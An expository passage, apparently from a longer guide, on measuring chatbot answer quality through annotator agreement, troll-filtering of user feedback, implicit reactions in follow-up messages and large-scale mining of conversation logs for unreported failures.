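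Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 answers. Each marks 10 as bad, and they agree on 90.

| | B: bad | B: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: good | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

By chance, both would say "bad" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of answers and "good" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The 90% agreement comes mostly from answers that both annotators marked as good. B agreed on only five of the ten answers that A marked as bad.

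If each annotator had marked half the answers as bad, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged whether each of 25 language model answers counted as a correction. They agreed on only 84%, but kappa was 0.68 because their verdicts were nearly balanced, with one person counting 13 answers as corrections and the other 11. A team should therefore not compare the kappa for a set of flagged answers, half of which may be bad, with the kappa for a random sample.

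Some researchers think that measures of this kind mislead when ratings are lopsided. *Beyond Factual QA* (2026), for which three fluent speakers rated each answer, avoided Krippendorff's alpha for that reason and used Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1, the version for simple categories, is 0.88 for the 100 answers above. The same verdicts look mediocre by one measure and excellent by another, so it is safer to publish the four counts as well.

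No measure of agreement can show that the annotators were right. If they all accept the wrong tax date, they agree perfectly.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing which verdicts are correct. The calculation can start from the majority verdicts. It estimates how often each annotator calls bad answers bad and good answers good, then uses these rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be bad. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

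Suppose the calculation shows that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first annotator calls an answer bad, and the other two call it good. The first verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is bad by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Each of the other two divides the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so together they divide them by 2.25. If good and bad were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the answer is bad are now about 8.4 to 1, or a probability of 89%, although the majority called it good.

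Statisticians call these methods latent class analysis because they sort items into classes that nobody observes directly. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, applied the idea to users who label a chatbot's messages as safe or unsafe, some of them dishonestly. In one of his illustrations, a helpful user labels 91% of safe messages and 14% of unsafe messages as safe, while a troll labels 35% of safe messages and 73% of unsafe messages as safe.

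If the helpful user says "safe" and the troll says "unsafe," a majority vote is tied. But both verdicts are evidence that the message is safe, because the troll usually says the opposite of the truth. If 70% of all messages are safe, the probability that this one is safe is 97%.

Ilagan tested the method on simulated users. It recovered the right labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls, as long as the trolls lied consistently. It did badly when most users answered at random, because random labels contain no information. The method can also separate messages into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is safe. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, which would be a poor assumption for flagged answers.

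The method needs several people to judge the same items. In Ilagan's simulation, five users labeled each message, but in a real product only one user normally sees an answer. Showing that user's conversation to other users would raise the privacy problems he mentions, so the method suits hired annotators better than users.

The calculation also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If four annotators keep accepting plausible errors and a fifth looks things up, it may rate the fifth as unreliable. A team can guard against this by mixing in answers it has already checked and seeing who judges those correctly.

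### Users who give false feedback on purpose

Some users try to make a chatbot misbehave or teach it the wrong things. Xu and colleagues classified about a quarter of the BlenderBot conversations as adversarial because an automatic filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each one.

Flags from adversarial conversations were not much worse than the rest, so people who abuse a chatbot evidently sometimes rate it honestly. Crowdworkers agreed with 64% of the "off topic" flags in adversarial conversations and 61% in ordinary ones. For likes, they agreed with 81% in adversarial conversations and 92% in ordinary ones.

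In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways of filtering out trolls. They gave simulated users about ten messages each to label as safe or unsafe, 200 in all. Half the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels and measured its error rate on messages with correct labels.

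Without any filtering, the error rate was 31%. To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the rest. Removing each label that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate to 19%. Also removing everything from users with too many disagreements cut it to 12%. A perfect filter would have reached 8%. A user's record helps because eight wrong labels out of ten are probably not honest mistakes, though a single one could be.

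Only 54% of the labels that the combined filter removed were false labels from trolls. When trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all safe, the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

Filtering by user made less difference with real feedback than in the simulation. Xu and colleagues trained a model on BlenderBot users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tested it on messages on which three annotators had agreed. Removing untrustworthy users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Trolls made up half of the simulated users and probably a smaller share of the real ones.

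Such a filter can also remove honest people who disagree with the model. A user who keeps reporting an insult that the model misses would look like a troll. Teams that use feedback for measurement should therefore report results both with and without the removed users.

### Disagreement between groups of people

Annotators may disagree about what is offensive or unsafe because they hold different views. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers excluded 19 raters whose work looked careless. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe," 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure."

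Suppose a third of such raters consider a conversation unsafe. If a team picks three of them at random, a majority will call it unsafe about 26% of the time, so the label depends on who is picked. Asking all 104 would give a stable majority for "safe," but that label alone wouldn't show that about 35 of them considered the conversation unsafe.

Deciding which raters are careless is difficult. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. But a rater who sincerely considers every conversation safe would give the same labels as one who clicks without reading. The researchers say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

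In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) looked for regional differences by asking 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found comments from social media. At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment. The regions split evenly on some comments. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called one remark about transgender students offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups.

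The researchers chose many comments that were likely to cause disagreement, and a majority among three or four people can easily arise by chance. People from the same region agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders. In North America, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.11 with other regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study is therefore stronger evidence that labels can depend on where annotators are recruited than that people in any region share one opinion.

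The case against averaging is strongest when most annotators are unlikely to be the target of a remark. If an answer insults a small religious group, most annotators may not notice, and a majority vote would discard the labels of those who did. Averaging also hides the difference between an answer that mildly annoys everyone and one that deeply offends a few people. Davani and colleagues do not treat any group's labels as more correct, and they warn that a difference between groups does not by itself justify different rules for each.

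A company still has to decide whether to change an answer, but it can also keep each annotator's verdict to see how many objected and whether they had something in common. If three annotators accept a wrong tax date and one rejects it, however, they disagree about a fact, and the team should look up the date.

### How many annotators to use

Teams commonly use three to five annotators per item. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* puts the usual number at one to five and attributes it to the assumption that this is enough to find a single correct answer. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether to judge more answers or use more people per answer.

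| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
| *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) | Rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents |
| *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) | For a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible comparisons of two models |
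| Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree* | About 1,000 ratings could capture the spread of opinion, with more than ten people per item |
| *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) | Spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 budgets tested, and a second extra label added only about a third as much as the first |

Much of the conflict arises because teams want to measure different things. According to a report on *Forest vs Tree* by the technology news site The Decoder, measuring the majority verdict requires many items with few raters each, while capturing the range of opinion requires fewer items with many more raters each. A team can use a few annotators per answer to learn which of two versions draws more justified complaints, but three annotators are too few to show whether an answer offends one user in ten.

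Teams can also overestimate how much information they have if they ignore that the same people judge many answers. One strict annotator who judges 200 answers may raise the number marked bad across the whole set. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of toxic comments. When they kept track of who had rated what, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They had made that difference large by randomly altering 30% of one model's responses. Smaller improvements would need more ratings.

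A team can ask two annotators to check each answer and bring in a third only if they disagree. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the first two will disagree on 32% of answers, so each answer will need an average of 2.32 verdicts. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with 23% fewer verdicts.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, saved more labelling by predicting which verdicts would disagree with the majority and skipping them. On two sets of images, they skipped more than 35% of the repeat labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. For contested answers, though, the skipped verdicts may be the ones that show a real difference of opinion.

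### Experts and models as annotators

Experts can catch errors that a crowd would miss, but they may also apply a different standard. In the DICES data, in-house safety experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed about 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of all cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Replacing the crowd with experts would have raised the share of conversations rated unsafe by 26 percentage points, even though the chatbot was the same. These experts also write the guidelines for other annotators, so they may have recognized violations that the crowd did not know about, but they may also have been stricter.

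Experts need clear instructions too. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, used three professional linguists for each recording. The linguists first rated 50 samples, discussed their disagreements, and helped the researchers revise the guidelines before the main work began. A team checking flagged answers could do the same with its first 50 and decide, for example, whether a correct but unhelpful answer counts as bad.

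Experts should review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, including some from unflagged answers, as well as the answers on which ordinary annotators disagree. Because experts are expensive, a team may send them only the disagreements, but it would then miss errors that every annotator accepted, such as a wrong tax date.

Language models are cheaper still, and researchers already use them to label large collections of conversations such as WildChat. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It recommends at least 100 items, and its experiments used three human annotations per item. The result usually stopped changing by 100 items, though more items gave a more precise score for comparing models.

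A language model used as an annotator can agree well with a human and still use the rating scale differently. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* first used a language model as one of its two annotators. On whether an answer was a correction, the model agreed with the human annotator more often than two humans later agreed with each other. But in 50 judgments on a five-level scale, the model never used two of the levels, while one human used four and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the model with a person. Its labels might have been good enough for counting corrections, but they could not have been used to identify which answers had become worse.

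Several models can vote on an answer in place of several people, but models may share more of their mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured how far a panel of nine leading models from seven families fell short of independent voting, using questions with answers from 100 people each. A team can run a smaller version of this test by having people check a sample of answers and counting how often two models are wrong about the same ones. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of the answers. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model adds little.

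## What the user's next message reveals about an answer

Many people who never press a feedback button still react to an answer in their next message, by asking again, correcting the assistant or thanking it. This implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user and often identifies what was wrong with the answer. Microsoft, for example, treats messages to its Copilot assistant as feedback, alongside clicks and ratings. But people write these messages to get something done, so a team has to work out which ones contain feedback on the previous answer.

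### Five kinds of reaction

Several studies use a classification from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the assistant answers "ten minutes," which gives a hard one.

| Reaction | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "How many minutes if I want the yolk runny?" |
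| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, ten minutes makes it hard. It should be about six." |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that from cold water or boiling water?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" |

The first four count as negative. Asking for clarification is the mildest, because it suggests the answer was on the right track but left something out.

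The scheme covers only reactions that are visible in the text. An older scheme had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped that category because nobody can recognize such a message without already knowing that the answer was wrong. The taxpayer who wrote "thanks" after getting the wrong date would therefore count as a satisfied user. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds tests of coding ability from real conversations, is stricter and counts thanks as praise only if they clearly refer to how useful the answer was.

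To see how common each reaction was, one of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection in which many users were trying out and comparing models. Users gave feedback at least once in 77 of them. The 101 cases of feedback were 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction, and 9 instances of praise. A second annotator reread some of the conversations and agreed fairly well with the first on which messages were feedback (kappa 0.65).

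Complaints outnumbered praise by ten to one, but bad answers didn't necessarily outnumber good ones, because users gain nothing from praising an answer and may get a better one by complaining.

### Messages that are hard to classify

A user asks for a pasta recipe, then replies that it should be vegan. The five-part scheme counts this as a correction, although the recipe was a reasonable answer to the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who give this example in their 2026 paper, used a model to separate complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question from those that reflected one person's wishes. The model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample of 165. About half of the complaints in these logs were therefore poor evidence of a general fault, though they might still interest a team that wants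 its assistant to ask about diet before suggesting a recipe.

It is also hard to tell a complaint from the next step in a task. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot lacked something. With this broad definition, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages in a random sample from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted messages by how they related to the previous task and classed only 2.9% as another attempt at it. They might well have classed the request for axis labels as extending the task. Two teams could therefore report very different rates of complaint from the same logs.

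A change of topic can look like a complaint too. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who was told how to build a search function and then pasted in a line of code that did not follow from the explanation. Given both messages, GPT-5.1 interpreted the jump as a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user had not reported any.

Saito and colleagues could check this because the users had marked which answers dissatisfied them. Some of those marks would surprise anyone reading only the text. One person asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, got ten, and wrote "5 more," but was dissatisfied with the ten. A Japanese user corrected the assistant, saying "No" and explaining which television broadcast they had meant, but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

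Praise also needs checking, since some of it is for answers that the model should have refused to give. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than a random sample. In the LMSYS data, these requests were also the most poorly written, and many were attempts to make the model break its rules. In WildChat, however, they were the best written.

Other users are dissatisfied but do not say so. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with an assistant and privately note their reactions. One participant, who was preparing for a trip, thought the assistant's checklist was generic and overlooked the conference they would be attending. Their next message only asked for a structured breakdown, which looks like an ordinary follow-up request.

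### How many answers draw a reaction

*Reading Between the Lines* compares ratings and follow-up messages in the same logs. The logs come from a coding assistant that Google's developers use, and they cover nine weeks ending in May 2025. The study sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. They had about 6,300 conversations and sent about 36,000 messages.

Developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers, or 0.6%. These ratings covered about 2% of the conversations. About 67% of the conversations had at least one follow-up message, and a language model could score the sentiment of each follow-up from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so when a message scored as negative, the researchers had a model pick out the developer's own words and scored those alone.

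The method could be applied to 67% of conversations, but most of the follow-ups were neutral. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. The combined 8% is still about 13 times the share of answers that developers rated.

There is also no follow-up to the last answer in a conversation, although users can still rate it. In these logs, that leaves out about 6,300 answers, or one in six, including some that solved the developer's problem and some that made the developer give up.

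Button ratings and sentiment scores seldom covered the same answers. Of the 200 or so rated answers, only 32 were followed by a message that the model scored as positive or negative. The ratings and scores were clearly associated on those 32, but a team that replaced its buttons with sentiment scores would lose feedback on most of the answers that users had rated.

Two of the researchers also labeled a sample of messages by hand, and the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time, both overall and for neutral messages. If this means that a quarter of the messages the model called neutral expressed some sentiment, the model missed more than 6,000 reactions, about twice as many as it found.

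ChatGPT's users appear to give far more praise than Google's developers do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) automatically classified a large sample of conversations. According to a summary by eDiscovery Today, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, while at Google negative ones were about seven times as common as positive ones. The tasks and definitions differ, and neither ratio should be read as a rate of satisfaction. Annotators checking the method also found the quality of ChatGPT conversations very hard to judge, and agreed at a kappa of only 0.13, according to the blog Thoughtful Technologist.

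### How well models detect feedback

Detecting feedback is harder than detecting sentiment because a user can complain in a neutral tone. The question about the runny yolk contains no negative words. A model has to compare it with the earlier request to detect that the user is asking again.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first detector, from 2024, used an open model called Mixtral. It marked 134 passages as feedback, and 58 of them were among the 101 cases that the human reader had found, for a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. The researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable. In one, a user asked the assistant how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector labeled the second question a request for clarification, but the researchers considered it a new request.

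Liu and colleagues wrote new instructions for GPT-4o-mini and tested them on 109 conversations in which they had labeled every user message after the first. Precision was 61% and recall 36%. For every 100 messages that contained feedback, the model found 36 and wrongly marked about 23 others, so a team that counted its output would report about 59 cases of feedback instead of 100.

A program that marked every message as feedback would have had about the same precision as the model's 61% and missed nothing, because by the researchers' counts at least six in ten of the messages in this test contained feedback. The model did better in an easier test, finding 69% of the cases when it was given only one exchange and the message that followed, which was always feedback. Long conversations seem to be a large part of the difficulty.

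In both studies, the correct labels came from researchers reading other people's messages. Saito and colleagues used the users' own reports instead. Their English data contains 824 user messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations, and 17.8% of them followed an answer the user had marked as dissatisfying.

They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve. A detector scores each message by how likely the user is to be dissatisfied, and the team chooses a cutoff above which a message counts as a complaint. Lowering the cutoff catches more dissatisfied users but produces more false alarms, so recall rises while precision usually falls. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

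Suppose a detector ranks ten messages, two of them from dissatisfied users, and places those two first and fourth. Messages from dissatisfied users make up all of the ranking down to first place (1 of 1) and half of it down to fourth place (2 of 4). The detector's score is the average of these two shares, 75%. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that ranks messages at random scores about the same as the overall share of messages from dissatisfied users, which is 17.8% in Saito and colleagues' data.

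| What the detector saw | Small model trained on the data | GPT-5.1, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Only the assistant's answer | 32.0% | 20.3% |
| The answer and the next message | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% |

Every score is above chance, but even the best detectors would raise about two false alarms for every dissatisfied user they found. The small model did almost as well from the assistant's answer alone as from the user's next message. This suggests that it had learned which kinds of answer tend to disappoint people, and that the next message added little. GPT-5.1 did better from the next message than from the answer, but it did worse when it saw both.

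Including the previous message helped a different type of detector, which looks for messages that are unusual compared with the rest. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER." That word is hard to interpret alone, but the change in style is noticeable after a full request. Adding the previous message raised one such detector's score from 20% to 33%.

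The earlier message gave no such advantage in smaller sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations. Each set had only 6 to 26 conversations, too few to show how speakers of any of these languages complain. A company still has reason to test its detector separately in each language before concluding that users in one country are happier than those in another.

### The dispute over what complaints are worth

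If a complaint contains useful information, a model that reads it should write a better answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on requests where the user had complained about the original answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request, one from the request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They then compared the two using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer.

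On the LMSYS data, the answer based on the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model's input was just the original request, and still only 48% when the input also included the complaint.

Training gave mixed results as well. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on each kind of answer, using requests from both collections. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained on the complaint-based answers scored higher in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, those models scored lower in all four. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow them less closely. They conclude that the signal is noisy.

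In 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints are useful and that automatic judges don't detect the improvement. They repeated the comparison with complaints from real conversations. A large model dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 70% when it was not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when an LLM judge compared the large model's two answers, it rated the one written without the complaint better 55% of the time and the one written with it better 33% of the time. The rest were ties.

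When only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge still chose it in just 34% to 54% of cases. The researchers also sorted the changes that the models made to answers with planted errors, and found that models made more changes of substance and fewer of style when they had read the complaint. The researchers think the judge favored more polished writing.

The weak point of this reply is how the researchers decided that a problem had been fixed. They used a model to check whether the new answer addressed the complaint, and an answer written to satisfy a complaint will tend to pass that check even if the complaint was mistaken. Suppose an American taxpayer gets the correct April deadline and insists that it is in May. An answer that switches to May would count as fixing the problem. The LLM judge, which saw the conversation but not the complaint, would rightly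 prefer the answer that says April, and the study would record this as the judge's error. The model's judgments on real complaints also matched human ones poorly (a kappa of 0.24, as noted before), so some of the cases may not belong in the comparison.

The experiment with planted errors avoids this problem, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and the simulated complaints were correct. The judge still missed many of the large model's corrections. This is good evidence that judges can overlook a real improvement, and it weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion, which also depended on automatic scores. The experiment does not show how often real users' complaints are right.

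Simulated complaints are also more informative than most real ones. In the main experiment, they contained exact instructions for repairing the answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues made the complaints vaguer, the benefit shrank.

| What the small model was told | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| That the answer was wrong | 60% |
| What the problem was | 66% |
| How to fix it | 81% |

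Only 18 of the 101 real cases in the 2024 count were corrections of the most informative kind. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a separate group, found that simulated users in general are easier to deal with than real ones. The simulated users give much more praise and reveal more about their situation.

A better test would show both repaired answers to the person who complained and ask which one solves the problem. Until someone runs this test at scale, a complaint is a good reason to reread an answer but only weak evidence that the answer was bad.

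### Copying, regenerating, editing and staying

Users also react without commenting on the answer. They copy it, ask for another version, edit it, keep talking or leave. A log can record most of these actions without a model having to interpret a message, but each action has at least two plausible explanations.

| What the user does | If the answer was good | If the answer was bad |
|---|---|---|
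| Copies it | Uses it in a letter or a program | Pastes it into another assistant to check it |
| Asks for another version | Wants a second idea to compare | Could not use the first |
| Edits the text | Adds a name and a date | Removes false statements |
| Sends many more messages | Builds on what the assistant gave | Keeps trying to get a usable answer |
| Leaves | Has what she needed | Has given up |

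Copying is most informative for text that people mean to use elsewhere, such as an email or a piece of code. Someone who asks for a tax deadline can read the date and remember it, so the lack of a copy doesn't indicate whether the answer was useful. *Reading Between the Lines* makes a similar point about acceptance rates, which work well for tools that complete a line of code because the developer either takes the suggestion or does not. A developer who chats with an assistant may never "accept" anything.

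*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* treats a request to try again as implicit negative feedback, and a request to continue as a possible sign that the answer was incomplete. Both are reasonable first guesses, but a user who wants names for a bakery may regenerate a good list five times, and a long story may stop halfway because of a length limit. Regeneration rates are therefore easier to interpret within one kind of task than across all of them. Edits give more specific feedback because the log can show which words the user changed, if the editing happens inside the product.

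Conversation length is the easiest of these signals to misread. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested which replies selecting for it favors, using conversations with Meta's BlenderBot. For each of several signals, they trained a program to predict which of the bot's messages would produce it. The program then chose the reply most likely to do so from 20 candidates, and crowdworkers compared its choice with the original bot's reply.

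Choosing replies that were likely to get any response did not make the bot better. Crowdworkers liked these replies about as much as the original ones, but the controversial share rose from 17% to 24.5% and the unfriendly share from 9% to 12.5%. The researchers suspect that controversial and unfriendly replies provoke people into answering. Choosing replies that were likely to get a joyful message of at least five words cut the controversial share to 8.5%, and crowdworkers preferred the results. Whether a user answers is therefore a poor measure of quality unless the team also looks at what the user says. BlenderBot was built for small talk, so the effect may be weaker for an assistant that people use for work.

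At Google, long conversations were more often a sign of trouble. Conversations with negative sentiment had about 10 user messages on average, against 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. This is partly because a longer conversation offers more chances to complain. If each follow-up had an 8% chance of being negative, the chance of at least one complaint would be 22% in a conversation with 4 messages and 53% in one with 10. But longer conversations also offer more chances for praise, and the positive ones were shorter than the negative ones, so developers who ran into trouble probably kept going for longer.

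Jin and colleagues' conversations were long for a different reason. Half had eight or more turns, and in 57% of their messages users extended or deepened the task they were already working on. Participants could choose tasks that interested them and had agreed to spend up to ten minutes on each of two tasks, which gave them a reason to keep talking. People who choose their own tasks and have time to spare may simply ask for more.

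A team can separate the two kinds of long conversation by checking whether later messages build on the answers or repeat the same request. It can also check whether people keep using the assistant. In the Google study, developers whose messages had been more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Developers who need a coding assistant for their job may keep using one that annoys them, and satisfied developers may move to a project where they don't need it.

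## Using conversation logs to find and classify failures

Clicks and complaints only show failures that users reacted to. To find the rest, a team has to read conversations in which the user seemed content. It chooses a sample, reads part of it closely, sorts the failures into categories, and uses those categories to label a much larger set of conversations. It can then count the failures, look for their causes, and turn the clearest cases into tests that later versions of the assistant must pass.

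### Choosing which conversations to read

Reviewers can find faults with the least effort in flagged conversations, because so many of them contain one. But a sample of only flagged conversations cannot give a failure rate. Suppose assistants A and B each gave 1,000 answers, and users flagged 40 answers from each assistant, 30 of them bad. Assistant A gave 100 bad answers in total, and its users flagged 30% of them. Assistant B gave 300, but its users knew less about their subjects and flagged only 10%. A reviewer would find the same proportion of bad answers in both flagged sets, although B fails three times as often.

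In a random sample, every conversation is equally likely to be selected, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all conversations. But uncommon topics hardly appear: if 2% of conversations are about medicine, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them.

A stratified sample takes a set number of conversations from each topic. A team might read 300 medical conversations and 700 others, and find 45 failures among the medical ones (15%) and 35 among the rest (5%). To get an overall rate, it has to weight each figure by that group's share of all conversations. If 2% of all conversations are medical, the overall rate is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.2%. Dividing all 80 failures by 1,000 would give 8%, which is too high because medical conversations are overrepresented in the sample.

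Finding rare failures requires a large sample. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs about 3 times in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, a person who reads 1,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 3 times in 1,000, but will probably miss one that occurs once in 2,000.

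Companies seldom share their logs, so outside researchers often use WildChat. Its makers gave people free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to have their conversations released without their names. The original collection holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Most are short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

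### Building categories and labeling at scale

Researchers usually develop failure categories by reading conversations. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) explored WildChat separately, then each reviewed 100 conversations by hand before they settled on eight types of failure. Reading was slow because some users wanted help with complex code or assumed a deep knowledge of pop culture, and checking a single answer could take extensive research. They therefore used language models for the large-scale labeling.

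A team that already knows which failure it wants to find can search for it instead, but some failures are hard to find this way. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) tested search systems on this kind of task in *OBLIQ-Bench*. One example is finding conversations in which an assistant agrees to a formatting rule, breaks it several turns later and never corrects itself. If nobody mentions the lapse, there are no telltale words to search for. Across five collections, including WildChat, even elaborate search systems missed most of the relevant texts, although a reasoning model reliably recognized them when given them.

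It therefore works better to have a model read every conversation once and describe any failure it finds. Tchuindjo and colleagues did this with 507,729 English conversations from 2025, taken from a later, larger edition of WildChat. They then grouped similar descriptions and had a stronger model merge the groups into standard types.

### Failures that users did not report

Potts and Sudhof used the same approach to estimate how many failures occur without the user openly signaling a problem. They took the English conversations in the original WildChat, removed those in which the assistant immediately refused and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 then labeled each one.

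| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Invisible: the user did not react to the failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user corrected the assistant, complained or asked again | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

In all, 62,557 conversations (63%) contained some failure. The model also assigned invisible and mixed failures to one or more of the eight types.

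| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops without getting what they wanted and does not say why |
| Silent mismatch | The assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting the assistant, which keeps repeating itself |
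| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | Someone catches the problem, but the user gets only part of what they wanted |
| Mystery failure | None of the other types explains what went wrong |

Walkaways were the most common, followed by silent mismatches and confidence traps. Each of the three outnumbered all the visible failures. The taxpayer who said thanks for a wrong date is an example of a confidence trap. Silent mismatches were also common among the failures that students reported in Ojewale and colleagues' study.

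Only 10 conversations were labeled mystery failures, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that few failures fall outside the other types. But they instructed the model to use that label sparingly and to prefer another type even if it fit only partially. The low count may be due as much to this instruction as to the quality of the types.

Visible failures were most characteristic of software development, where users can run the code and many are experts. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing, and confidence traps were more typical of factual subjects. A team that ranked topics by complaints might therefore focus on coding and neglect subjects where users cannot spot mistakes.

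### How the models reached agreement

At first, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label the conversations directly. The two models agreed on 86% of labels for a set of 10,000 conversations, with a kappa of 0.62. The researchers considered this agreement too low and split the work into two stages.

In stage one, models marked which of 63 specific events occurred in each turn. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as a factual error or a contradiction, and 13 concerned the user, such as frustration or a repeated request. In stage two, the labeling model decided whether the conversation had failed, and how, from a short report instead of the conversation itself. The report listed the events that three models had marked and noted where they had disagreed. Agreement rose to 94%, and kappa to 0.84.

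That rise is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both models worked from the same report in stage two and a mistake in it would mislead both. Agreement in stage one better measures whether the models saw the same thing in a conversation. Kappa in that stage was 0.49 for factual errors, 0.46 for false confidence and 0.55 for missing what the user wanted. For walkaways, the most common type, it was 0.81 when the models used the report and 0.16 when they read the conversations. When the models saw both the conversation and the report, their agreement on whether the conversation had failed fell to 91%, perhaps because the conversation gave them reasons for doubt that the report left out.

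Potts and Sudhof give no figure for how often the final labels match a human's. They argue that Opus 4.6 is so much more capable than the models behind WildChat that it can reliably detect those models' failures. This is plausible for factual errors, but a capable model still has to guess what the user wanted. Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, a company whose business is finding such failures, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their data and code, so others can check the result.

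### How far the 79% depends on short conversations

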